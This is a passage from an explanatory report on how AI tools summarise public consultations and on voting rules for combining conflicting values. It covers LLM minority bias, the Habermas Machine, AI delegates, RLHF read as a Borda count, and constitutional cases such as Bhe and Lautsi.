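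These results are encouraging, but the Department for Transport included too few people from some of the groups most likely to have trouble. Only seven participants had no formal qualifications, and only eleven were 70 or over. All the participants could use an online survey platform in English. The Department also did not test whether the tool overlooks themes that matter more to some groups. A tool that labels disabled people's responses accurately could still have left their main concern off its list of themes.

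### Writing the summary

The final summary usually leaves out more of what people said than any earlier step. The Independent Water Commission listed the five most common themes for many of its open questions. On one question with 361 written answers, the fifth theme appeared in 9% of them, so a point made by 25 people would not have been listed.

An LLM that summarises responses directly also has to decide what to leave out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models do this. The researchers built a dataset, DeliberationBank, from 3,000 opinions, with 300 Americans answering each of ten questions. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries. For each of 4,500 judgements, a new participant wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated how well a summary represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for making policy the summary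 was. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score all 18 LLMs.

To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked all the participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model's summaries represented people who thought so less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The tariff gap is larger than it looks because the original ratings of 1 to 5 fill only the middle half of that scale, so 0.08 is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale.

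The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by at most 0.002. Fewer than 10% of the people in the two minority groups were in both. Some people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, and some people with very unusual reasons did not realise they were unusual. An office that wants to protect minority views therefore can't rely only on people to identify themselves as holding one.

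General-purpose LLMs were poor judges of the summaries. Their ratings never correlated with people's by more than 0.4, so they could easily miss the minority gap. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since only one person made each judgement. The researchers' own trained judge did better overall, but its correlation with people was still only about 0.48, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap was the same for every model.

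In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five LLMs summarise European Parliament debates and checked how accurately each summary conveyed what each member had said. An ordinary similarity score can miss errors about individual speakers, because a summary can reverse one speaker's position and still resemble the debate as a whole. The models tended to leave out people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. They represented parties left of centre better than others, mainly because the summaries omitted less of what those parties' members had said.

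Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The disadvantage of speaking in the middle shrank greatly when the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the results. The differences between parties and languages remained. A health office could use the same method on long submissions, but it would still need to check those in minority languages by hand.

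### The Habermas Machine

A consultation collects opinions but gives people no chance to answer one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people in small groups do this. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

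Everyone in the group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16. One LLM drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the winning statement, the system drafts and ranks revised versions in the same way, and the group votes again. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes.

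In the 2024 trials, which involved more than 5,700 people, about 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Participants approved more strongly of the statements after the AI revised them in response to criticism, and groups ended less divided than they began. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that predicting and combining people's rankings contributed most to approval. Asking an ordinary chatbot for a "fair summary" would leave out this step.

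The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After the criticism round, the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight, perhaps because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. This is the reverse of majoritarian bias, and whether it is a fault depends on what is at stake for the minority. If two women in a group of ten would have to ask their husbands for permission, there is a good case for giving their criticism extra weight.

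The people who built the Habermas Machine also ran these trials. They replicated the main results with a demographically representative British sample, but the groups were small and no policy depended on the outcome. An organised lobby would have much more reason to exaggerate its objections than these volunteers did.

### AI delegates

Even with an AI mediator, people have to find time to take part. A newer idea is to give each person an AI delegate that learns their views and takes part for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports on a public website that works this way. The delegate interviews its user, keeps notes, joins debates once it assesses its information as sufficient, and writes and ranks statements without consulting the user again. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 delegates.

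The AI delegates wrote similar opinions. On a measure of how similar opinions in the same debate are, where 1 means identical, opinions that delegates wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions were no more distinctive when delegates kept longer notes on a user, or when people brought delegates they ran themselves, which were presumably built on a wider range of models. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual. Even so, the pattern suggests that delegates fill the gaps in their notes with the model's default answers.

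Users could correct anything their delegate had said, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own delegates did so. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but some may never have looked, so an office could not safely count uncorrected opinions as approved. Correcting a delegate's notes also changed only what it said in future, not what it had already contributed.

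Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate but not deliberate for them. It could translate, summarise long arguments and help people express themselves. They point to evidence that people who take part in well-run discussions learn more about the issue, sometimes change their minds, and accept results they had opposed. A person who sends an AI delegate instead gets little of this. Low and colleagues also leave open whether delegates can change anyone's mind. For now, an office should treat delegates' opinions like those of synthetic respondents, which may suggest arguments but cannot show that anyone agrees with them.

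### When agreement hides a conflict

Suppose a mediator produces the statement "Women should receive good care in a way that respects their families." Nearly everyone in the district could approve of it, including the men who want the consent rule and the women who would suffer under it. But it fits all three clinic designs, so it doesn't help the minister choose between them. It also makes the district look more united than it is.

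Several critics have made this objection to the Habermas Machine, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) brings their arguments together. Volpe points out that Habermas did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what the system optimises means choosing what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also warn that such tools can take the politics out of political questions. For a value pluralist, the problem is that agreed wording can hide a real loss. If the women give up privacy for the sake of harmony at home, the record should show that loss.

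Habermolt provides some evidence for the objection. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two LLM judges scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how directly a policymaker could act on it. The statements that the delegates chose together scored 1.5 and 2.2, while those from a single LLM told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether the specific statements represented the participants, so it is unclear how much representativeness a statement loses by being specific. But wording that stays close to everyone's opinion often seems to become vague.

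Defenders of mediation have reasonable replies. In the 2024 trials, the criticism round gave dissenters more influence. Tessler and colleagues add that designers can change how the system combines rankings, for example to give minorities more weight. Enríquez and colleagues argue that good discussion transforms disagreement instead of suppressing it. A government also has to choose one clinic eventually, so it helps to know what most people could accept.

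These replies show that mediation does not have to silence minorities, but an agreed statement can still leave out disagreements. Zaghouani proposes that every group statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Here the line might read, "Participants disagree about whether a husband should have any say in his wife's treatment." Next to the agreed statement, the office could also publish a map of where groups agree and differ, like those the online platform Polis produces.

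### Checking what happened to minority views

An office can track minority views through the process. Before the analysis starts, staff who have read a few hundred responses choose about ten uncommon points and note which responses make them. Afterwards, they check whether the concern about neighbours has its own theme, how many of the known responses the tool matched to that theme, and whether the summary mentions it. If the tool matched only 20 of the fifty, the problem is in the matching, but if it matched 48 and the summary still omits the concern, the problem is in how the summary was written.

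Zaghouani suggests a further test for summaries that an LLM writes. Each sentence should link to the responses behind it, but similar wording doesn't prove that a response influenced the sentence. The office can therefore remove the fifty responses and generate the summary again. If the new version differs from the original no more than two ordinary runs differ from each other, those responses had no detectable influence. This proposal hasn't been tested, but it would take little effort to try.

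The summary should also report counts and reasons separately. One part can state how many people responded, how many came through each campaign, and how common each theme was. The Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than an exact percentage, because respondents are not a sample of the public. Another part should list every distinct reason, including any that only one person gave, without ranking them by popularity. Two thousand letters giving the same reason would then raise a count but add only one line to the list. The office should also disclose how it used AI, as Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies parliament, told Stokel-Walker.

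Finally, participants should be able to contest how the summary represents them. Zaghouani would allow each person three challenges per round, and more for people from under-represented groups. The allowance for people in those groups might be 3 + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of participants. Each of the fifty women would get almost five challenges, while a member of a 60% majority would still get three. But experience with Habermolt suggests that few people will use this right unless prompted.

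The office should therefore show the draft summary to the participants. It could ask 100 people who made uncommon points and 100 who made common ones to rate from 1 to 5 how well the draft represents what they wrote. If ratings typically vary by about one point, the office could measure the difference between the groups to within about 0.3 points, which is enough to detect a gap as large as the one on tariffs. People who give a low rating should be able to say whether the summary misrepresented them or they have since changed their minds, because only a misrepresentation calls for a correction. If the office rejects a correction, it should publish the participant's own wording beside the summary.

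## Choosing a rule for combining conflicting values

Even when an office reports every view accurately, people may still want incompatible things. Suppose a hundred residents care about the timetable of their town's only swimming pool. Option A makes every session mixed. Option B keeps most sessions mixed but reserves some hours for women. Option C has men and women swim at separate times in all sessions. Sixty residents rank A over B over C. The other forty, whose norms discourage mixed bathing, rank C over B over A.

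### Five rules and two answers

Majority voting compares the options two at a time. If A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40, A wins. The Schulze method gives the same answer whenever one option beats all the others, but it is also useful when majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In that case, it compares chains of victories, rates each chain by its narrowest win, and picks the option with the strongest chains.

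The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets 120 points (60 × 2), B gets 100 and C gets 80, so A wins again.

These rules use only the order of people's preferences. Suppose we also know that each resident gets a benefit, or utility, of 10 from their first choice, 8 from their second and 0 from their third. Adding up the utilities favours B, and so does maximin, the rule of choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person.

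| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and Schulze | Pairwise contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda | Points | 120 | 100 | 80 | A |
| Sum | Total utility | 600 | 800 | 400 | B |
| Maximin | Lowest utility of any resident | 0 | 8 | 0 | B |

The rules pick different options because they treat the value of a second choice differently. If a second choice is worth *m* points, B's total is 100*m*, which exceeds A's 600 when *m* is above 6. Borda in effect fixes *m* at 5, halfway between first and last, whatever people feel. Maximin picks B for any *m* above zero, so at *m* = 0.1 it would take nearly all of the benefit from the sixty to give each of the forty a tenth of a point. Majority voting has the opposite fault, since it leaves the forty with nothing even when each of the sixty would lose very little by compromising.

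### How a minority can block an option

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a way to protect minorities without measuring utility, called the proportional veto core. A coalition of voters can block an option if all its members prefer a large enough set of other options to it. The condition is:

share of the menu they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the voters

The core consists of the options that no coalition can block. In the pool example, the forty can block A because they all prefer B and C to it, which is two thirds of the options, and they need more than 0.6. The sixty can block C because they prefer two thirds of the options to it and need only more than 0.4. Nobody can block B, so it is the only option in the core. The forty prefer only C to B and the sixty prefer only A to B, and one third of the options is below both thresholds.

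If the split is 70 to 30, the minority can no longer block A, because 2/3 is less than 0.7. The majority can now block B, because 1/3 is greater than 0.3, so only A remains. With these options, the result changes when the majority exceeds two thirds.

The core therefore gives a minority influence in proportion to its size, so it guarantees nothing to a small group, however much that group stands to lose. The thirty residents who will not swim in mixed sessions lose the pool, just as the forty would under majority voting. Any protection that should not depend on a group's size has to be part of a rights floor, which the office applies before it counts anything.

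### Who writes the menu

Because the condition depends on shares of the menu, whoever writes the menu can change the result. Suppose the sixty add A2, which is A with a slightly later closing time. The forty prefer only B and C to both versions of A. That is half the menu, below their threshold of 0.6, so they can block the version they like less but not the other. The sixty now prefer two of the four options to B, which is above their threshold of 0.4, so they can block the compromise and a version of A wins.

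The forty can do the same by adding three near-copies of C, which brings the number of options to six. They prefer all four versions of C to both A and B, and 4/6 exceeds 0.6, so they can block A and B. The sixty cannot block every version of C, because they prefer only A and B to all of them, and 2/6 is less than 0.4. The minority of forty therefore gets its first choice.

A menu can also leave out a compromise without any trickery. If the town builds the menu by asking each resident to nominate a timetable, it receives sixty nominations for A, forty for C and none for the compromise, B, so B never reaches the vote.

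*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) proposes using the core to choose among AI-written statements. It accepts that the menu of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, but argues that sensitivity to the menu can be useful. Suppose an LLM drafts 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. Under the core, a small minority can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the menu. The Schulze method gives no extra weight to exact duplicates, so if voters see the 99 neutral drafts as interchangeable, the insult can win with only a slight majority.

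An office can limit abuse by fixing the list of options before it learns how people rank them. It should merge options that differ only in trivial ways, and let each side object to a merger or propose a missing compromise. These steps still require judgement, because a difference that seems trivial to the office, such as closing time, may matter to residents who work late.

### Testing the Habermas Machine's rule

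The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to select its group statements. Chooi and colleagues object that the method is majoritarian, since it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Minorities had influence on average across groups in the machine's 2024 trials, but that doesn't guarantee influence for the minority in any particular group.

To compare rules, Chooi and colleagues had an LLM play 100 voters of varied backgrounds, write one statement for each and rank all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. They repeated this ten times for each of six American political topics. They applied each voting rule to a random sample of 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured how far the winner was from the core of the full population. Their measure, the critical ε, is the smallest increase in the blocking threshold that would leave no coalition able to block the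 winner. Zero means that the winner is in the core or right at its edge.

| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0268 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 |

Veto by consumption always picks from the core of the sample it is given, so it was likely to do well. Plurality, which counts only first choices, did worse than picking a statement at random. Schulze winners were typically about ten times further from the core than the winners under veto by consumption, but still close to it. On abortion, raising the threshold by about one percentage point would have protected the average Schulze winner. The case against Schulze therefore rests mostly on what it allows when opinion divides as it does over the pool,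 and less on its typical results. Simulated voters are also poor substitutes for real ones, although the rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections and surveys.

A different result matters more for an office in a district with unusual views. When the researchers asked an LLM to write a common-ground statement from the topic alone, it came about as close to the core on abortion as Schulze did. When all the voters were conservatives, the LLM's critical ε on abortion rose to 0.28, worse than a random choice from the voters' own statements. Describing the sampled voters to the LLM reduced this to 0.11, while veto by consumption stayed near 0.001. The compromise an LLM writes seems to depend on an assumed population, which may not match the actual voters.

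Chooi and colleagues also give a simple procedure for long menus. It picks a random voter, removes the remaining statement that this voter likes least, and repeats until one statement is left. The number of voters needed depends on the precision wanted, not the size of the population. But the procedure would be a bad way to choose between three timetables. Two random residents would each strike one out, and B would survive only if they came from opposite sides, which happens about 48% of the time.

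### Choosing several statements

A summary for ministers can include several statements, so no single statement has to be acceptable to everybody. But the summary should not give every place to statements the majority favours. Justified representation is a minimum standard for preventing this. If *n* people choose *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement must include at least one person who approves of a selected statement.

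Suppose the pool summary has room for five statements, so a group of twenty is large enough to be entitled to representation. The sixty all approve of four statements in favour of mixed sessions, and the forty all approve of one in favour of separate sessions. Everyone approves of "The pool should be clean." Choosing the statement about cleanliness and the four for mixed sessions satisfies justified representation, because every resident approves of at least one selected statement. But the minister would not learn from the summary that forty residents want separate sessions.

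Balanced justified representation closes this gap. It matches each resident to one selected statement, with about the same number of residents per statement, and every group of twenty with a shared view must have a statement of its own. The statement about cleanliness can then represent only twenty people. At least twenty of the forty still need another statement, so the one about separate sessions must be included.

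*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several ways of selecting opinions, using data from real online discussions. No method was best on every democratic criterion. Rules based on justified representation represented participants better, and a version that also avoided near-duplicates gave the best balance of proportionality and variety in lists of one to five opinions. But these rules don't guarantee representation to small groups, such as a group of fifteen when a hundred people share five places.

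The online platform Polis looks for agreement between groups instead. Participants vote on one another's statements, and the software uses the votes to sort them into opinion groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes these as sets of people who tend to agree with each other. For each statement, Polis estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree:

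*p* = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together, according to The Computational Democracy Project. If every resident votes on the three timetables and approves of their first and second choices, B scores 61/62 × 41/42, or 0.96. A scores 61/62 × 1/42, or about 0.02, and C scores slightly less. A group's size hardly matters. If only five residents opposed A and 95 supported it, B would still win easily. Under the proportional veto core, those five would have no influence.

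That protection depends on the software recognising the five as a group. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that the software always finds between two and five groups. The study also explains that each new grouping starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, and nobody can reproduce them from the exported data alone. Unlike the protection in Polis, the core's guarantee covers every possible coalition, whether or not anyone has identified it.

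*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that searching for agreement between groups did not reward vague wording in Polis data, where highly ambiguous statements did not win support from both sides. In data from the Habermas Machine, ambiguous group statements did not win over people who had opposed the proposal, and they made its original supporters less enthusiastic. A clear statement can still avoid the dispute, though, as the statement about cleanliness does.

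### The vote hidden in AI training

Developers combine conflicting preferences whenever they train a language model on human feedback. They show raters two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. Finally, they train the language model to give high-scoring answers.

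*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this amounts to a Borda count under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, so an answer that wins more often has a higher score. If the hundred residents were the raters and the three timetables were the answers, A would win 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, and the fitted scores would be about 0.27, 0 and −0.27.

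Training can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. In the standard method, the model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(*β* × score), where *β* sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If the three answers start out equally likely, the model recommends A 43% of the time when *β* is 1 and 93% when it is 10. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without any restraint on training, even a tiny majority gets its answer every time. Many developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win.

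The comparisons leave out information that might have helped the minority. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that such comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, or whether the rater is expressing a personal wish or a view of the public good. No amount of this data would reveal that the forty value B at 8. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that training will smooth away rare but important preferences, an effect it calls "minority erasure".

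Near-copies cause trouble here too, and language models produce a lot of them. Suppose the raters also see B2, a paraphrase of B that everybody ranks just below the original. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B now beats A by 200 points to 180, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Raters who understand the method can also exploit it. In the original three-way vote, if the forty pretend that B is their first choice and C their second, B beats A by 140 points to 120.

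Borda has some advantages, even when it is adopted by accident. Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, and in tests by Chooi and colleagues it came closer to the core than any other standard rule. But real training is less reliable than the ideal version, because one set of parameters has to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where the reward model ranks a pair of answers in the opposite order from every rater.

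One of several proposed remedies is to change who the raters are. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 raters from an existing pool so that the panel matched the make-up of American adults on seven characteristics, including age and religion. They then trained small models only on the panel's choices. These models came first under six ranking methods when judged on 75 principles that a separate representative panel had drawn up. This approach corrects a skewed pool of raters, but it would not help the forty, because a perfectly representative panel of residents would still divide 60 to 40 and A would still win.

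Kim and colleagues change the rule so that the model gives each answer with a probability that partly reflects how many people rank it first. For the pool, their basic method gives A 43% of the time, and B and C 29% each. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training gave some groups' favourite films no chance of being recommended, while the basic method gave each at least 49% of its proportional share. However, the basic method's recommendations beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training. A mixture like this may suit a chatbot that talks to thousands of people, but the pool needs one timetable.

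Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a set floor. A floor of 5 for every resident would leave only B. In the paper's analysis of 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot answers, standard training left some people worse off than random choices would have. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. This remedy comes closest to meeting the forty's objection, but it needs an estimate of each person's utilities, and somebody has to set the floor.

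An office that fine-tunes a model on which of two draft briefings its staff prefer is holding the same kind of hidden vote. It should at least find out who the raters are and whether the same minority of them is regularly outvoted.

### Weights in multi-criteria analysis

Weighted scores like those for the three clinic designs are a simple form of multi-criteria analysis, which combines scores on several criteria rather than rankings from several voters. Suppose the town forecasts visits and costs for the three timetables, then rescales each measure so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100.

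| Option | Weekly visits | Yearly cost | Visits score | Cost score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | £100,000 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 900 | £120,000 | 100 | 60 |
| C | 700 | £150,000 | 33 | 0 |

If visits have weight *w* and cost has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 100 − 100*w* and B scores 60 + 40*w*. B wins when *w* is above about 0.29. C cannot win, because B is better on both criteria.

As with the clinic, the office should express this weight as a concrete trade-off. B is forecast to bring 300 more visits a week than A for an extra £20,000 a year, which is £1.28 per extra visit. The council should choose B if it thinks an extra visit is worth more than that. If B brings only 150 more visits a week, the cost rises to £2.56 per extra visit.

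Asking people how "important" cost is, without saying how much money is at stake, can lead to mistakes. Suppose the council gives visits a weight of 0.2, so that A beats B by 80 to 68. Somebody then adds a hopeless option D, which costs £300,000 and attracts 600 visits. This widens the cost scale and raises B's cost score from 60 to 90. With the same weights, B now beats A by 92 to 80. The office can avoid this by showing people the actual ranges before asking for weights, and asking again if the ranges change.

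To test whether a ranking changes under different weights, the office can calculate the point at which the winner changes and check whether anyone with a serious claim to be heard favours weights beyond it. With more than two criteria, a computer can try thousands of combinations of weights. If B wins for 80% of them, that does not make B 80% likely to be right, because nobody may favour most of those combinations. It is more informative to test the weights that councillors, swimmers and taxpayers give.

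Combining those people's weights brings back the voting problem. Suppose six of ten councillors give visits a weight of 0.2 and four give them 0.7. The average weight is 0.4, which selects B. If each councillor instead votes for the option their own weight selects, A wins six to four.

People may also agree on a criterion's weight but mean different things by the criterion. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both put security first, one of whom wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. At the pool, "equality" might mean the same sessions for everyone, or an equal chance to swim. Both sides could rank equality first, and a combined ranking that did the same would not resolve their disagreement. The office therefore has to agree on what each criterion measures before it collects weights.

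If the council would not trade something for any amount of another value, such as a resident's physical safety, that should be a constraint rather than a weighted criterion.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings has a serious flaw, and people sometimes conclude that the choice of method is arbitrary. The theorem applies to methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

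- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, each option loses to another by two to one. Borda avoids cycles but breaks the second condition, so adding a paraphrase of B could change the order of A and B.

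The theorem does not show that all methods are equally bad or fail equally often. Everyone at the pool agrees that B lies between A and C. When people can arrange the options on one line like this, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite, majority voting with an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. Similar restrictions help with other problems. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), which studies how to represent many people's rankings with a few, finds that one kind of proportionality is impossible to guarantee in general but possible when preferences have this shape.

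Arrow's conditions also rule out using how strongly people feel. The sum and maximin rules avoid Arrow's result by using that information, but anyone who uses them has to justify comparing one person's feelings with another's.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

We can't tell from residents' rankings whether an 8 for one person equals an 8 for another. Suppose the pool matters *k* times as much to each of the sixty as to each of the forty. A's total is then 600*k* and B's is 480*k* + 320, so A overtakes B once *k* is above about 2.7. Raising *k* changes nobody's ranking and nothing that people would do when choosing for themselves. Sceptics conclude that the sum has no factual basis.

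The objection is strong against precise totals but weaker against rough comparisons. To choose between A and B, the office only needs to know whether *k* is above 2.7, and it can judge that by looking at what people would lose. If the forty would stop swimming altogether under A, while the sixty would lose three hours a week under B, it is hard to believe that the sixty have nearly three times as much at stake. People who know how the office will use their answers have a reason to exaggerate, so attendance and the distance to other pools are better evidence than people's own ratings of their distress.

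Another option is to multiply people's utilities together instead of adding them. Multiplying all the sixty's utilities by *k* would then multiply every option's product by the same factor, so it cannot change the winner. B wins because A and C each give somebody zero, which makes their products zero. But the result depends heavily on what counts as zero, which is also a judgement.

### When a minority's veto protects privilege

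Rules that help minorities also help privileged minorities. Suppose the forty are long-standing club members who have always had the pool to themselves, and the sixty are newcomers to the town. A opens the pool to everyone, B admits newcomers only on weekday mornings, and C keeps them out. If the rankings are the same as before, the proportional veto core again selects B, so the newcomers still have less access to a public pool than the club members do.

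The core gives the status quo no special position, unlike a constitutional veto that keeps existing law in place until a large majority agrees to change it. The sixty can block C even if C is the current arrangement. In practice, the status quo can still gain an advantage if the club drafts the menu and lists several versions of the current arrangement.

The office should therefore remove options that breach a rights floor before applying any rule. If the law forbids excluding residents from public facilities because of when they arrived, it rules out both C and this version of B. Extra protection for a minority also needs a reason beyond the group's small size. The strongest reasons are that its members would lose something they cannot get elsewhere, and that the same people lose vote after vote. Where neither applies, majority voting is easier to defend, because today's losers can expect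 to win on other questions. The office should choose its rule before it sees the rankings. Otherwise, an official could try all five rules and report the one that gives the answer he or she prefers.

### Which preferences enter the count

All these rules start from a list of people and their preferences, and changing the list can matter more than changing the rule. Suppose thirty of the original forty are husbands who never swim but want their wives to swim separately. These are external preferences, since they concern how other people live. If the office leaves them out, the split is 60 to 10. A then wins under majority voting, Borda, the proportional veto core and total utility (600 to 560), and only maximin still selects B. If instead twenty-five of the sixty never swim and just dislike the other group's customs, leaving them out gives the forty a majority over the remaining thirty-five,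 and majority voting selects C.

None of the rules can determine whether to leave these people out, because a mathematical rule treats a wish to swim and a wish to control somebody else's swimming as the same kind of input. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues more generally that a fair procedure among people with unacceptable values may endorse those values. It therefore argues for a fixed minimum of substantive commitments, while acknowledging that this would exclude a great many preferences that people really have.

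*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public decide how much weight each group's preferences deserve, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. That is better than leaving the question to whoever writes the software. But the council needs members and a voting rule, and a vote to choose those would need its own rule. At some point people have to rely on an authority they already accept, such as a constitution or an elected parliament, and be able to challenge how its power is used.

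## Legal and political arrangements for competing values

Constitutions and parliaments already deal with conflicts between a group's norms and other people's values, and an office that uses AI has to work within its country's arrangements. Law can treat a local norm in three ways. Judges use it as evidence when it helps establish a fact, such as who supports a widow. It is a protected interest when the state needs a good reason to interfere with it, although other interests can still outweigh it. It is a source of law when it determines what someone is legally entitled to.

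### Constitutional rights and the Bhe case

In a country with enforceable constitutional rights, a person can ask a court to strike down a law or custom that limits one of those rights. Many such courts then apply a proportionality test. The state has to show that the limit serves a legitimate purpose, that it helps to achieve that purpose, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the harm to the right. South Africa's constitution lists similar factors. It also requires courts to apply customary law where relevant, subject to the constitution.

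Vuyo Mgolombane died near Cape Town in 2002 without a will, leaving his partner, Nontupheko Bhe, and two young daughters. The official version of customary law passed a man's property to a male relative, so a magistrate made Mgolombane's father the sole heir, who planned to sell the family's property to pay for the funeral. Defenders of the custom argued that an heir also inherits a duty to support the dead man's dependants. Defenders of the half share similarly say that a brother must house his sister.

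In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), the Constitutional Court tested that argument against how people lived. Many families no longer shared a household with their wider kin, and heirs often took the property without supporting anyone. Although the court considered customary law worth protecting, this evidence counted heavily against the rule, which did too little for its stated purpose to justify discriminating against women and against children born outside marriage.

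The judges disagreed about the remedy. The majority distinguished the official customary law fixed in statutes and textbooks from the "living" law that communities practised and were already changing. It thought it had too little evidence to define the living rule, so it applied the country's general inheritance statute, adjusted for men with several wives. Justice Sandile Ngcobo would have let women inherit under customary law and allowed families to agree on which system to use. His approach would have kept more of the custom, but a daughter might have found it hard to refuse what her relatives wanted.

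This arrangement protects individuals, including those who disagree with their own group. But it helps only people who know their rights and can get to a court, which many rural widows can't. Judges who rely on past practice can also miss a change under way. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the same court avoided this mistake when it upheld a decision by the Valoyi community's own traditional authorities to let a woman become chief.

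Some legal theorists, including Stavros Tsakyrakis, object that proportionality requires judges to weigh things that share no scale. For a value pluralist, this is a serious objection to the last step of the test, where judges compare the benefit of limiting a right with the harm to that right. The objection is less serious in a case like *Bhe*, where the custom was already failing to serve its own purpose.

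### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Its judges often leave national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to decide how to apply a right. The margin tends to be wider on religion and morals, and where European states disagree.

Soile Lautsi objected to the crucifixes in her sons' state school in northern Italy. Seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in her favour in 2009, but the court's Grand Chamber reversed the decision by 15 votes to 2 in *Lautsi v Italy* (2011). The Grand Chamber called a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol, found no evidence that it influenced pupils, and noted that Italian schools let pupils wear headscarves. It said that tradition could not excuse a breach of rights, but it let Italy decide whether to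 display crucifixes because European states had no common approach.

*S.A.S. v France* (2014) concerned a French law against covering the face in public. The applicant, a Muslim woman, said that nobody had pressured her to wear a full veil. The judges rejected France's arguments from gender equality and public safety, because a state could not invoke equality against a practice that women themselves defended, and a blanket ban went further than safety required. They still upheld the law by 15 votes to 2, because France could protect the conditions for "living together", which they thought included seeing one another's faces.

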